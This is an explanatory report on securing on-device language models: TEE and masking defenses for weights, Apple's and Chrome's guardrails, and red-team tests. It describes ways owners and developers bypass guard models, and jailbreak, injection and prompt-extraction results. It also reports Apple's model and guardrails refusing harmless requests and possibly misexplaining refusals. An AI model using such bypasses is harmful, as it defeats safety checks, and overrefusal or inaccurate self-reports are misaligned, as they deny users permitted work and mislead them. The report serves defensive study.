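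Developers can also disguise a model so that someone who finds it can't make sense of it. Huang and colleagues compare several tools that do this. ModelObfuscator renames and rearranges the parts of a model, which adds about 1% to the delay and 20% to memory use, but the model remained vulnerable to someone who watches the app run. A later tool, DynaMO, links the model's operations so that they produce the correct values only when run together. It reduced the share of weights an attacker could extract to 52.5%, from 98.8%, and needed 28% more memory. All such tools are limited because the disguised model must give the same answers as the original, so the correct values must appear on the user's device at some point during inference.

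A trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt model weights where the device's owner can't read them. In Offline Model Guard, a research system in the survey, the developer supplies the encrypted model only after attestation succeeds. The TEE alone can decrypt it, so the owner has the file only in encrypted form.

### Running the whole model in a TEE

Most phones already have suitable hardware. Arm's TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and ordinary apps, and a secure world, which runs a few small trusted programs. Phone makers use the secure world for jobs such as managing keys, which need little memory, whereas a language model needs gigabytes.

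Wang and colleagues tested this with an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that takes about 8 GB. Phones have at most 24 GB of memory, so reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps. Securing the memory only when the user sends a prompt is slow, because TrustZone can protect just eight regions and each must be one unbroken block. The operating system must first move other data to clear that space, which took up to 4.2 seconds. Preparation took 11.6 seconds in total, including starting the software and reading and decrypting the model file.

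The computation was slower still. Phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for AI arithmetic, but the normal world usually controls it. Without the NPU, the TEE took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt on the main processor.

Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM to reduce both delays. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so TZ-LLM starts computing with the first layers while it makes room for the later ones, reads them from storage and decrypts them. If memory is plentiful, it also keeps some of the early weights in secure memory between requests.

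To use the NPU, TZ-LLM splits the driver, the software that operates the chip. The full driver and the system code it depends on total an estimated 60,000 lines, and a bug in any of them could expose the weights if that code ran inside the TEE. So the full driver stays in the normal world and schedules jobs, while about 1,000 lines of code in the TEE take control of the chip and run the secure job.

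The researchers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with 16 GB of memory, using four 8-bit models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the time to first token, measured on three sets of realistic tasks, and the speed of generating later tokens, measured on a fixed prompt.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed after the first token |
|---|---|---|
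| A plain TEE design | 76–91% shorter | 1–23% faster |
| An unprotected model that loads from storage for each request | 5–28% longer | 1–5% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8–21% longer on two task sets; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chat prompts | 1–5% slower |

How much delay the protection adds depends on how people use the app. Someone who opens an assistant twice a day would have to wait for an unprotected model to load too, so the TEE adds little delay. In a chat with many short messages, an unprotected app could keep the model in memory and start answering much sooner. Compared with loading from storage, the added delay was 22–55% for prompts of 128 tokens and 10–15% for prompts of 512 tokens, because more of the loading and decrypting can happen during a longer computation.

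TZ-LLM hides most of the time it takes to clear an unbroken block of memory. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an unbroken block. It uses the processor's virtualization features, which normally let several operating systems share one machine. A small monitor program controls which pages of memory the operating system can reach, and it can withdraw any page, wherever it is in memory. Securing 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds on the test board, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block. The operating system can't read the withdrawn pages, but it can request them back when other apps need memory.

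Wu and colleagues tested FlexServe on a NanoPC-T6, another development board with 16 GB of memory, using 8-bit models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the first token arrived 10 times sooner than with a plain TrustZone design and 2.4 times sooner than with an improved one. When the device had to load the model from scratch, later tokens came about 3% more slowly than from an unprotected model. Other apps kept 97% of their normal performance.

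The figure of 2.4 comes from a comparison with the improved design, which Wu and colleagues built themselves using the NPU and the same overlapping of loading with computation. They didn't measure it against TZ-LLM itself. The advantage also depends on how full the memory is. With no background load, the two designs took about the same time to produce the first token from a freshly loaded model.

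Wang and colleagues had rejected page-by-page protection because it slowed other apps in their tests, by 2% on average and by as much as 9.8%, and because it doesn't by itself stop other hardware on the device from reading memory directly. FlexServe's monitor also blocks that direct access, and it switches its protection off when no secure model has run for a while. These are reasonable answers to the objections, but they add about 4,500 lines of highly privileged code, and the secrecy of the weights depends on all of that code.

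Both systems come from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Neither team measured protected inference on an ordinary phone, so the slowdowns there may differ. App developers can't adopt either design on their own, because TZ-LLM changes the operating system inside the TEE and FlexServe's inference program needs the device maker's signature. Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted way to run models in a TEE without special work by the developer. A company that makes both the phone and the model could build one, but a small developer would have to wait for the phone maker.

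Neither system defends against physical attacks. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker with the right equipment could read the weights from the memory chips. Wang and colleagues expect future hardware to solve this. Ignoring such attacks is reasonable when the threat is malware, but it leaves a serious gap when the attacker is the phone's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time.

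### Masking the weights for an ordinary GPU

A developer can also split the model's work between the TEE and an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Typically, the GPU multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices, which is most of a language model's computation. The TEE does the lighter operations, such as rescaling the results between layers. The matrices contain nearly all the secret weights, and the device's owner can read the GPU's memory, so the TEE masks the weights before sending them to the GPU.

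One common mask works as follows. Let W be a secret matrix of weights with n rows and n columns, and let X be the input, with one row of n numbers for each token. The model needs the product XW. The TEE chooses two thin random matrices A and B, each with n rows and only r columns, and gives the GPU a masked matrix:

W′ = W + ABᵀ

Bᵀ is B turned on its side, so that ABᵀ has the same size as W. The GPU computes XW′, which equals XW + XABᵀ. The TEE knows A and B, so it can work out the unwanted part and subtract it:

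XW = XW′ − (XA)Bᵀ

For example, suppose n = 2, r = 1, W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), A is the column (1, 2), and B is the column (3, −1). Then ABᵀ has rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), and the GPU receives W′ with rows (5, 0) and (6, 1). For the input X = (1, 2), the GPU returns XW′ = (17, 2). The TEE computes XA = 5, multiplies it by Bᵀ to get (15, −5), and subtracts that from (17, 2) to get (2, 7), which equals XW.

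The TEE saves no multiplications in this example, because its correction takes four, as many as computing XW directly. The saving grows as n increases relative to r. For n = 4,096 and r = 8, multiplying one row of X by W takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, multiplications. The correction takes 4,096 × 8 for XA and another 8 × 4,096 for the product with Bᵀ. The total is 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

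A mask in which every entry is an independent random number would hide W much better. But the TEE would then have to multiply X by that mask, which takes the same 16.8 million multiplications as computing XW. It can't do this in advance, because X depends on what the user types. The TEE could therefore compute XW itself, without the GPU, for the same amount of work.

The correction can be small because a few numbers describe the whole mask, but this also weakens the mask. In the large example, the mask uses 65,536 random numbers to hide 16.8 million weights.

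### How fast and how secret a split model is

In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) measured how much faster a model runs when split between a TEE and a GPU than in the TEE alone. They used a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 and SGX, Intel's TEE, and reported that a customized LLaMA-2 model produced 17.4 tokens per second on the GPU alone, 1.8 in the TEE alone and 8.4 when split. The split version was therefore 4.7 times as fast as the TEE alone and about half as fast as the GPU alone. The model had only four layers, while the smallest standard LLaMA-2 has 32, so the ratios are more informative than the speeds.

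It's harder to tell how much SecureInfer protects. According to the abstract, the nonlinear operations run in the TEE, but the paper's list of components assigns some of them, the activation functions, to the GPU. Nayan, Zhang and Sun also assume an attacker with an ordinary user's access to the device, but the owner of a laptop can usually get full administrator rights.

Removing a mask can take a large share of the time even when it needs only a small share of the multiplications. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a mask with r = 4 on a matrix of 768 rows and columns, where the correction needs about 1% as many multiplications as the full product. The GPU finished its part in 0.24 milliseconds, but the TEE took 9.5 milliseconds to remove the mask. Under ArrowCloak, a recent masking scheme,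 one block of a small language model took 923 milliseconds, including 6 milliseconds of GPU computation. Most of the rest was spent moving data between the TEE and the GPU and removing the masks. The TEE side of this prototype ran in Python, so better engineering should reduce the delay.

Masking also works poorly with quantization, which most on-device models depend on. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and adding a random number to it usually produces a value that no longer fits in 4 bits. Wang and colleagues cite this incompatibility as a reason to keep the whole model in the TEE. One scheme, TSQP, gets around it by training the model with quantization in mind, which adds work before the model ships.

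The main doubt about lightweight masks is whether they keep the weights secret. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that many published schemes combine just four operations. The TEE can reorder the columns of a matrix, multiply each column by its own factor, change a small number of entries, or add a mask like ABᵀ. Each operation takes little compute to undo but leaves some of the original structure visible. The researchers found that even when a scheme uses all four, enough structure remains for an attacker to build a close copy of the model.

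They tested the weight transformations from five published schemes, and a combination of all four operations, on language and image models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The copies averaged about 90% accuracy on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. An attacker with the unmasked weights reached 91%. An attacker who had only a little training data and the public model the developer had started from reached 62.5%.

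The masks did stop a less capable attacker. Training the masked weights further without removing the masks gave only about 40% accuracy, worse than starting from the public model. So a mask prevents simple copying, much as encryption does for apps that nobody studies closely.

Every secret model in the experiments was adapted from a public one, and the attack uses the public original. The results therefore don't show how well a mask would hide a model that a company had trained from scratch and never published. Many app developers do adapt public models, however, so the tested case is common. The experiments also tested only classification, and a model that writes long answers may be harder to copy.

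Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations that mix rows and columns more thoroughly. Adding these reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62%, about what the attacker could get without the secret weights, while the delay stayed close to that of earlier schemes. But the researchers tested the new design only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it, and they explicitly do not claim that it is universally secure.

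Their caution seems right given the recent history. After an earlier attack had broken lighter masks, Huang and colleagues credited ArrowCloak in July 2026 with a 6.5-fold improvement in defense. But in the September tests, copies of models under ArrowCloak reached 90.3%. A broken scheme is also worse for shipped weights than for most software, because an attacker can save the masked weights today and wait for a better attack, and a later update can't protect that saved copy. Changing the masks frequently isn't a safe remedy either, since Zhou and colleagues found that it can make copying easier.

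A developer who adapts a public model can also use TEESlice, a system covered in Huang and colleagues' survey. It keeps the developer's private additions in small slices inside the TEE, while the GPU works with the public part. This leaves much less to hide on the GPU. However, the developer has to plan for it before training, and Wang and colleagues object that some of the model's parameters remain outside the TEE.

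### Confidential GPUs on a customer's premises

Masks are unnecessary if the GPU is part of the protected hardware. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that works with a TEE on the server's main processor, such as Intel's TDX, to protect the GPU too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the weights stay encrypted on the main processor, on the link to the GPU and in the GPU's memory, so the server's operator can run the model without reading it.

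*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, considers this approach a poor fit for devices outside data centers, which lack the GPUs it requires. The approach suits a bank or ministry with its own server room better than someone with a phone. The survey also points out that the GPU's protection depends on the TEE in the main processor.

Google uses confidential computing to offer Gemini, whose weights it doesn't publish, on customers' own premises. Google Distributed Cloud brings Google's cloud services into a customer's data center, and Google Cloud says it manages the infrastructure. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Gemini was in preview there on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. In July, Google announced that Indian companies could run Gemini entirely within their own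 infrastructure, with its supporting services cut off from the public internet, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026).

The announcements mostly promise to keep the customer's prompts and training data from whoever operates the servers. But Google also needs to protect its model from the customer, who has the machines. The Paypers' *nvidia teams up with google cloud to bring ai reasoning to businesses* reports that the same technology lets the model's owner guard against unauthorized access and tampering.

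Confidential mode seems to slow inference only slightly if the GPU works for long stretches without exchanging much data with the main processor. The Blackwell benchmark reports that changes to software and settings make confidential inference almost as fast as ordinary inference. For the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that identified transfers between the main processor and the GPU as an important source of delay, and a study in which switching between models took longer in confidential mode. A customer who loads one model and keeps it running should therefore lose less speed than one who switches often.

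A vendor can't rely on the hardware alone to protect model weights from a customer who has the server in the building. In 2025, researchers used attacks such as TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. The Blackwell benchmark therefore goes too far when it lists people with physical access to the server among those whom confidential computing keeps out. A contract helps deter a customer such as a bank, which risks a lawsuit and the loss of the service if it opens a sealed server. Phone owners have less reason to hold back, because opening the device at home puts little more than the phone at risk.

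### Queries and ignored verdicts

Someone who can't read a model's weights can still send it prompts and train a substitute on the answers. Nayan, Zhang and Sun tested this attack against SecureInfer. With their defenses in place, the substitute's tokens matched the original's up to 56.4% of the time. One of those defenses slightly altered the model's outputs, because keeping the weights in a TEE doesn't stop an attack that works without reading them.

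Hiding a filter's weights doesn't prevent the device's owner from bypassing it. If a guard model inside a TEE returns its result to an ordinary app, the owner can change the app to ignore that result.

FlexServe signs each response to prove that it came from a particular prompt and model. A remote server can check the signature when deciding whether to accept the result. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that on the device itself, an attacker who controls the operating system can alter an ordinary app's inputs and outputs, or change the app so that it skips the check.

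To enforce the guard model's verdict, the developer also has to protect the release of the answer. FlexServe lets another program inside the TEE call its models, which Wu and colleagues say protects both the input and the output. Such a program could pass the prompt to the language model, keep the answer in secure memory, run the guard model on it, and release the text to the ordinary app only if the guard approves. An owner who removed the guard would then get no answer.

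Neither team tested this arrangement. The TEE would need memory for both models, and it would have to withhold the answer, or at least each fragment, until the guard had checked it. The arrangement would also be pointless for a model with open weights, because the owner could run another copy outside the TEE. Even with secret weights, the owner could keep rewording a request on the device until the guard let an answer through.

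## Which checks do browsers and operating systems run on the device?

Apple already ships a simpler arrangement of this kind that doesn't rely on a TEE. The operating system supplies the language model, guard models check its input and output, and the app receives either an answer or an error. Chrome also supplies one model to all websites, but Chrome's developers promise less about the filters around it. A website or app that supplies its own model has only the filters its developer adds.

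A check in the operating system or browser can restrain the developer of an app or web page. Most users never see the prompts that an app sends to a model, and the app's developer may be careless or dishonest. If the check runs in software that the app can't alter, it applies to the developer even if the device's owner can get around it.

### What Apple's guardrails check

Apps use Apple's built-in model through the Foundation Models framework. Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) lists three inputs that the company's guardrails cover: instructions, which come from the app's developer and apply to the whole session; prompts, which ask for a particular answer and may contain the user's text; and tool calls, which let the model use functions that the app provides, such as a search. A filter that read only the user's latest message would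 miss harmful text in the instructions and tool calls.

The guardrails also check the model's output, so they can block a harmful answer even if someone wrote the prompt to get past the input check. Because of its refusal training, the model may also decline a request that the guard models let through.

Apple also trained the model to prioritize instructions over prompts, and it tells developers never to put a user's words in the instructions. In Apple's diary app example, the developer instructs the model to answer gloomy entries with empathy, and the app passes each entry as a prompt. Apple acknowledges that such instructions can fail.

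When the guardrails block something, the app receives an error called guardrailViolation instead of an answer. Apple advises developers to explain the problem if the user asked for the result, and perhaps to offer an alternative. If the app made the request on its own, it can ignore the error and show nothing.

In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer asked for errors that identify the offending content. Such errors would help honest developers deal with false alarms, but they would also help someone looking for gaps in the filter, for the same reason an exact score does.

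Apple (2025) writes that the framework "enforces a base level of safety" and that a background process of the operating system generates the text. The article doesn't specify which process runs the guard models. If the system process runs them, which would be the sensible design, an app's developer can't delete the step that calls them, because the developer controls only the code in the app's own process. The developer can only choose among the settings Apple offers.

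The guard models have also become more specialized by language. In 2025, Apple trained them on data for particular languages and kept a multilingual adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for many languages. In its article on the 2026 models, Apple describes language-specific guardrail models and red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers refine the tests. Apple reports significant progress there but gives no error rates by language. A developer with users in Finland and India should therefore test the app in Finnish and Hindi instead of assuming that it behaves as it does in English.

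### The permissive setting

A strict filter could block a news app from summarizing a report about a murder. For such tasks, Apple offers a permissive setting that apps can choose when they summarize, rephrase, or otherwise transform existing text.

Descriptions of this setting differ. An Apple employee told developers in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that they could use it to "turn the guardrails off". *Safety and Best Practices*, a chapter of a developer's book on the framework, says it doesn't disable safety. Both can be true if "guardrails" means only the guard models. The setting stops the guard models from raising an error over sensitive text, but the model's refusal training remains in its weights.

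An app can't delete Apple's check, but it can ask the system to relax it. The example code for Apple's Python tools includes the same option, so a Mac owner can select it in a short script without building an app.

The permissive setting works only for plain text. Many apps instead use guided generation, in which the model fills in fields the developer defined, such as a player's name and date of birth. The default guardrails apply to those requests whatever setting the app chose.

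| What the app asks for | Default setting | Permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The guardrails can return an error. The model may also refuse in an ordinary sentence. | Sensitive input doesn't by itself cause a guardrail error. The model may still refuse in an ordinary sentence. |
| Defined fields | The guardrails can return an error. The app can detect a refusal by the model as a separate error. | The same as the default setting |

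In August 2025, Apple staff confirmed on the forum, in *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, that apps could catch refusals as errors only with guided generation. In plain text mode, a refusal arrives as ordinary text, which software can't always distinguish from a summary. The developer who started the thread was running much of the app's news through the model twice, once with guided generation and once in plain text, because he couldn't predict which would work. Apple staff also warned that if asked why it had refused, the model might give an inaccurate explanation.

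Apple's *Foundation Models updates* (2026) lists error types added in June 2026 that separate model problems from session problems. These should make failures easier to sort, but an app still has to decide what to show a user whose harmless request has failed.

### What Apple leaves to the app developer

Apple tells developers that they remain responsible for what their apps do, and a general filter can't catch every problem. For example, a recipe for a bagel with nuts isn't offensive, but it could hurt someone with an allergy. Apple suggests that the app show a warning or let users set dietary restrictions. For a trivia game that should avoid certain subjects, it suggests extra instructions, a list of blocked keywords or, for developers who know machine learning, their own classifier.

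The developer also decides how much of the prompt the user controls. A chatbot that passes whatever the user types to the model is the most flexible design and the riskiest. The app can reduce the risk by placing the user's words inside its own prompt. It can also offer a fixed list of prompts, which gives the developer complete control over that text but rules out most of what people want from a chatbot.

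NatashaTheRobot, a blog for app developers, describes a study-plan app with an added check that uses Apple's model to judge whether the subject is acceptable. If the app streams the plan, it should finish the check before it displays anything. If it waits for the complete plan, it can reduce the delay by running the check while it writes the plan, and discard the plan if the check fails.

Anyone who can alter the app can remove this extra check, but Apple's guardrails beneath it stay in place. Apple compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes line up. The layers probably fail together more often when the same small model checks the request and writes the answer. The blog also warns that a model this small may be less sophisticated at evaluating requests.

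Apple recommends that developers test their apps with both ordinary prompts and prompts likely to cause safety problems, and check that the apps handle errors sensibly. Developers can use another language model to grade the answers if there are too many to read.

### Chrome's shared model

Chrome runs Gemini Nano in an isolated process with limited access to files, according to Island, and can restart the process if the model crashes. This isolation protects the computer but doesn't prevent the model from producing harmful text, such as a threatening letter.

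Chrome downloads a prompt-template file for summarizing that includes the words "You are a skilled assistant". Island's engineer easily decoded the file using definitions in Chromium's public source code. The engineer also found a diagnostic page in Chrome where the computer's owner can load Gemini Nano and type prompts directly, without the limits that apply to websites' interfaces. The template therefore improves the summaries but doesn't restrict what the owner can ask the model.

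Chrome has separate models for filtering content. DEJAN's *Chrome AI Frameworks & Models*, Dan Petrovic's inventory of the browser's local models, lists Text Safety, which looks for harmful or inappropriate text, and its newer replacement, Generalized Safety, which covers more kinds of content. The inventory doesn't show that every prompt from a website passes through one of these models. A site that needs a filter should test whether Chrome blocks the content it cares about, and add its own filter if Chrome doesn't.

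Chromium's security FAQ, which DEJAN reproduces, says the guardrails on Chrome's AI features "do not form a security boundary". If someone types a prompt and gets inappropriate text back, Chrome's developers treat it as ordinary feedback, not a vulnerability. They also don't count it as a vulnerability when a web page merely influences an answer, even through invisible text, because they think it's impossible to catch all such text.

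But the FAQ says it may be a security issue if instructions hidden in a page cause an AI feature to take an unintended action or leak information, and the developers want such cases reported. This distinction seems sensible, because a user who asks for offensive text isn't attacking anyone, unlike a page that gets the browser to send out the user's data.

The FAQ covers Chrome's own AI features, such as its writing help, not websites that call Gemini Nano. Still, developers of those sites have no reason to expect a stronger guarantee and shouldn't rely on Chrome's filters to stop a determined user.

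### Pages and apps that bring their own model

With WebNN, the page's script converts the user's words into numbers before calling the browser's interface, and converts the output back into words afterward. The browser receives only mathematical operations and the numbers to run them on, so at that stage it has no readable prompt or answer to check. Chromium runs the operations in its graphics process, under isolation similar to Gemini Nano's. This isolation protects the computer but doesn't filter the content.

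The only content checks on such a model are therefore those the page's own script calls, like the toxicity classifier in Google's comment demo. If the developer leaves the check out, or the user edits the script to disable it, no system filter replaces it.

Since June 2026, Apple has let developers use almost any language model through its framework, whether the model runs on the device or on a server, as it announced at its developer conference. The guardrail setting is an option of Apple's own on-device model, so the guardrails may not cover models that developers bring themselves.

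This makes the system's check easy to avoid without breaking anything. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer whose users import personal material, such as journals, considered catching the guardrail error and passing the text to a downloaded model instead. He had a good reason, since the guardrails had blocked an entry in his own journal about a violent crime against a friend, but a dishonest developer could do the same.

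| Model | Content checks | What the app or page can change |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's built-in model | Guard models on input and output | It can relax the check for plain text, or use another model |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Separate safety models, which Chrome doesn't treat as a security boundary | It can write its own prompts, or use another model |
| A web page's own model | Only those the page's script calls | Everything |
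| An app's own model | Only those the app calls, unless Apple extends its guardrails to such models | Everything except any checks Apple adds |

Windows also supplies apps with a small model, Phi Silica, and Android supplies one, Gemini Nano, through a system service called AICore. As on Apple's devices, how much a filter restricts an app depends on whether the system or the app runs the filter and how much the app is allowed to relax it.

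A determined owner could remove any of these checks, though removing Apple's guard models would mean altering the operating system, which is harder than modifying an ordinary program like Chrome. Most people who want a model without filters don't need to do either, because they can install an open-weight model.

A company can add its own check to its employees' browser. Island advertises that its browser can read prompts and answers, including those exchanged with outside AI services, and can redact or block sensitive information before it leaves the device. The check doesn't need support from the web page. These are the vendor's own claims. The check also helps only if the employer stops employees from using a different browser for the same work.

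### Harmless text that Apple's guardrails block

A filter that blocks too much can drive away the developers it is supposed to cover. During the test releases of iOS 26 in 2025, a developer building a news reader complained that the guardrails rejected many articles from mainstream outlets, especially about politics, and any article about someone's death. Another developer, building a camping assistant, reported errors on more than half of prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to pitch a tent.

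In the third test release, the guardrails blocked a developer's question about the capital of France. The developer got answers about the fictional Gondor and Westeros, and suspected that the names of real countries triggered a filter for political topics. Questions about real countries worked again in the next release. Apple's staff apologized for the false alarms, asked for examples and recommended the permissive setting for news summaries. They also asked developers to include Siri's language and region in their reports, because these influence the guardrails.

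*Safety and Best Practices* describes an app in which people write about trauma and grief. At first, only about 60% of its prompts got through Apple's guardrails, although the author considered the questions appropriate. The share rose to nearly 100% after many rounds of adjustment, including use of the permissive setting. The chapter also reports that Apple had relaxed the guardrails somewhat by the time iOS 26 launched.

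In February 2026, Apple announced improved guardrails in iOS 26.4 that were meant to block harmless content less often. But the same update changed the language model, and a developer reported in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* that refusals rose from almost none to about 30% of requests. Fewer false alarms from the guard models don't help an app much if the language model itself refuses more often.

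In a later complaint, *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests from an app already on the App Store had begun to fail around the release of iOS 26.5, after working a couple of weeks earlier. Another developer wrote on Apple's forum about a health app that summarizes users' own glucose and menstrual-cycle data. The app had worked on iOS 26, but the model refused every prompt in a test release of iOS 27, even with the permissive setting.

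In August 2026, the developer of a snooker app found that the guardrails blocked questions about Judd Trump, a professional player, presumably because of his surname. According to *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the permissive setting solved the problem for plain text. But the error still occurred with guided generation, which the app needed to fill in its player cards.

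Nobody can estimate a false-alarm rate from these posts, because developers whose apps run smoothly have little reason to write on the forum, and several of the problems arose in unfinished software. The posts are better evidence of which subjects cause trouble: politics, death, crime and health. People may particularly want to keep their words about these subjects on the device.

Moving the model to a server doesn't necessarily prevent guardrail errors on harmless content. One developer who used Private Cloud Compute on iOS 27 reported frequent errors when analyzing harmless songs, and said identical requests sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

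Wrongful blocking can also reduce safety, because each false alarm gives a developer another reason to choose the permissive setting or use a different model, perhaps one with no filter. The strictest guardrails may therefore check fewer of the requests that need checking.

### How well Apple's guardrails stop attacks

In June 2025, the Taiwanese security company CyCraft tested Apple's defenses on a MacBook Pro running the first test release of macOS 26. *A First Look* (2025) reports that Apple's system blocked 70.4% of CyCraft's 196 attempts to override the rules in a system prompt. CyCraft called these attempts prompt injection, although they were in the user's own prompt rather than in an email or web page that the model was reading.

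They also ran 2,280 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce content it is supposed to avoid, and 300 attempts to extract the system prompt. For both, a higher score means better resistance.

| Model | Injection attempts blocked | Jailbreak score | Prompt-extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model with guardrails | 70.4% | 99.5% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning off | 69.5% | Not stated | 58.2% |
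| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.5% | 95.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55.1% | 92.9% | 44.1% |

Apple's system led Qwen and GPT-4.1-nano on injection by about two attempts out of 196. With a sample of that size, chance could move a result by about six percentage points either way, so the test doesn't show that Apple's system was better than those two. Its lead over Llama is probably too large to be due to chance.

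CyCraft counted an attack as blocked if the guardrails returned an error or the model kept to its rules. That is reasonable for measuring the whole system, but it doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Each layer's contribution matters when deciding where checks should run, because an app that uses the permissive setting gives up some of the guardrails' protection but keeps the model's own.

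The jailbreak score of 99.5% may partly reflect a filter that was too strict. Most of the score came from guardrails blocking prompts before the model answered. The test gave full marks whenever the guardrails returned an error, and this part of it included no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Developers were complaining about excessive blocking during the same series of test releases.

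The prompt-extraction result matters less on a device than on a server, because the device's owner may be able to find the system prompt in the app's files.

CyCraft also tried Apple's advice to write important rules in capital letters. This raised the share of blocked injection attempts from 70.4% to 76.0%, or 11 more attempts. CyCraft calls the gain significant but reports no repeated runs. Capital letters are easy to try, but almost a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

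The guardrails did worse against an attacker that could adapt. The researchers had another language model revise each of 50 harmful requests in response to Apple's model's answers. In 13 cases (26%), they judged that Apple's model eventually gave technical detail that an attacker might find useful, and they considered five more answers ambiguous. These were judgments about borderline material, so the 26% isn't directly comparable with the jailbreak score, but it is closer to what a device's owner can do with unlimited attempts.

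In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reported that researchers at RSAC, a security conference organizer, had got past Apple's on-device filters in 76 of 100 trials. The researchers had notified Apple in October 2025, and they said Apple had since added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

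## What does a safety check cost on a device and on a server?

A larger guard model might have stopped more of the attacks on Apple's filters. But on a phone, it would have to share memory, processor time and battery with the language model it checks, and the user would have to wait for its result.

### The cost of guarding one answer

As an illustration, suppose a phone runs a language model with 3 billion parameters and a guard model with 1 billion. The user sends a 200-token prompt and gets a 300-token answer.

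At 4 bits per weight, the language model takes 1.5 GB of memory and the guard takes 0.5 GB, so the guard increases memory use by a third. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe memory as the main obstacle on many phones, because an app that uses a lot of it can run into the operating system's limits.

To estimate the computation, assume that a model does two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, an approximation that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also use:

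language model: 2 × 3 billion × 500 tokens = 3.0 trillion operations

guard model: 2 × 1 billion × 500 tokens = 1.0 trillion operations

The guard adds a third more arithmetic but can add less than a third more time. The language model writes its 300 tokens one at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all 1.5 GB of weights from memory, or 450 GB in total. The guard receives text that already exists, so it can process many tokens at once and needs to read its own 0.5 GB only once or a few times. Moving data also uses power, so the guard probably adds less than a third to battery use, though this is an inference because Fedorov and colleagues report no battery measurements.

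The user is more likely to notice the delay. At 30 tokens a second, the answer takes 10 seconds to generate. If the app streams it, the user can start reading almost immediately. If the app holds the answer until the guard has checked all of it, the user waits the full 10 seconds plus the time the guard takes.

How much a guard adds to computation and memory depends on the size of the model it guards. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) paired a 1-billion-parameter language model with a guard of the same size. This raised the computation per token from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations and doubled the memory. The share of safe responses to a set of harmful prompts rose from 71% to 99%. However, the responses were judged by a larger guard from the same family, which probably misses some of the same unsafe responses, so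 the 99% may be too high.

Alfarra and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm think a separate guard needs too many resources to run on devices, so they train soft prompts to replace it. A developer who wants to keep a separate check can reduce the resources it needs in several ways, but each lowers safety or accuracy.

### Checking only the prompt

An app can check only the prompt and stream the answer unchecked. This removes the 10-second wait. The guard also reads 200 tokens instead of 500, which reduces its work in the example to 0.4 trillion operations.

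In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt check that runs on phones and has only 15 million parameters. They trained it on prompts written by GPT-4o, half of which a model should answer and half it should refuse. The check took about 135 milliseconds on average across three Android phones, and up to 480 milliseconds for the slowest prompts on a Pixel 8.

The researchers compared LiteLMGuard with guards that normally run on servers. Most of those guards have at least 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of 120 harmful requests that each guard caught. The researchers sent each request directly and then disguised it with two jailbreak methods. DeepInception hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, and AutoDAN searches automatically for natural-looking text that gets a model to comply.

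| Guard | Direct requests | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard (on a phone) | 96.7% | 100% | 84.2% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 95.8% | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 94.2% | 0.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 82.5% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 92.5% | 77.5% | 45.0% |

With a second set of 50 requests included, LiteLMGuard caught about 94% overall, slightly less than ShieldGemma. This is impressive for such a small model, but both sets contained only harmful requests, so the figure doesn't measure how often the guard refuses harmless ones. Its perfect score on DeepInception doesn't show that it can tell a harmful request inside a story from an ordinary story.

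The researchers did test harmless prompts when they chose the model, and it misclassified 2.25% of the prompts in that test. But those prompts came from the same source as the training data, so the error rate with real users could be much higher. Nakka and colleagues also recommend further training against sophisticated attackers. This matters on a phone because the owner can test attacks in private.

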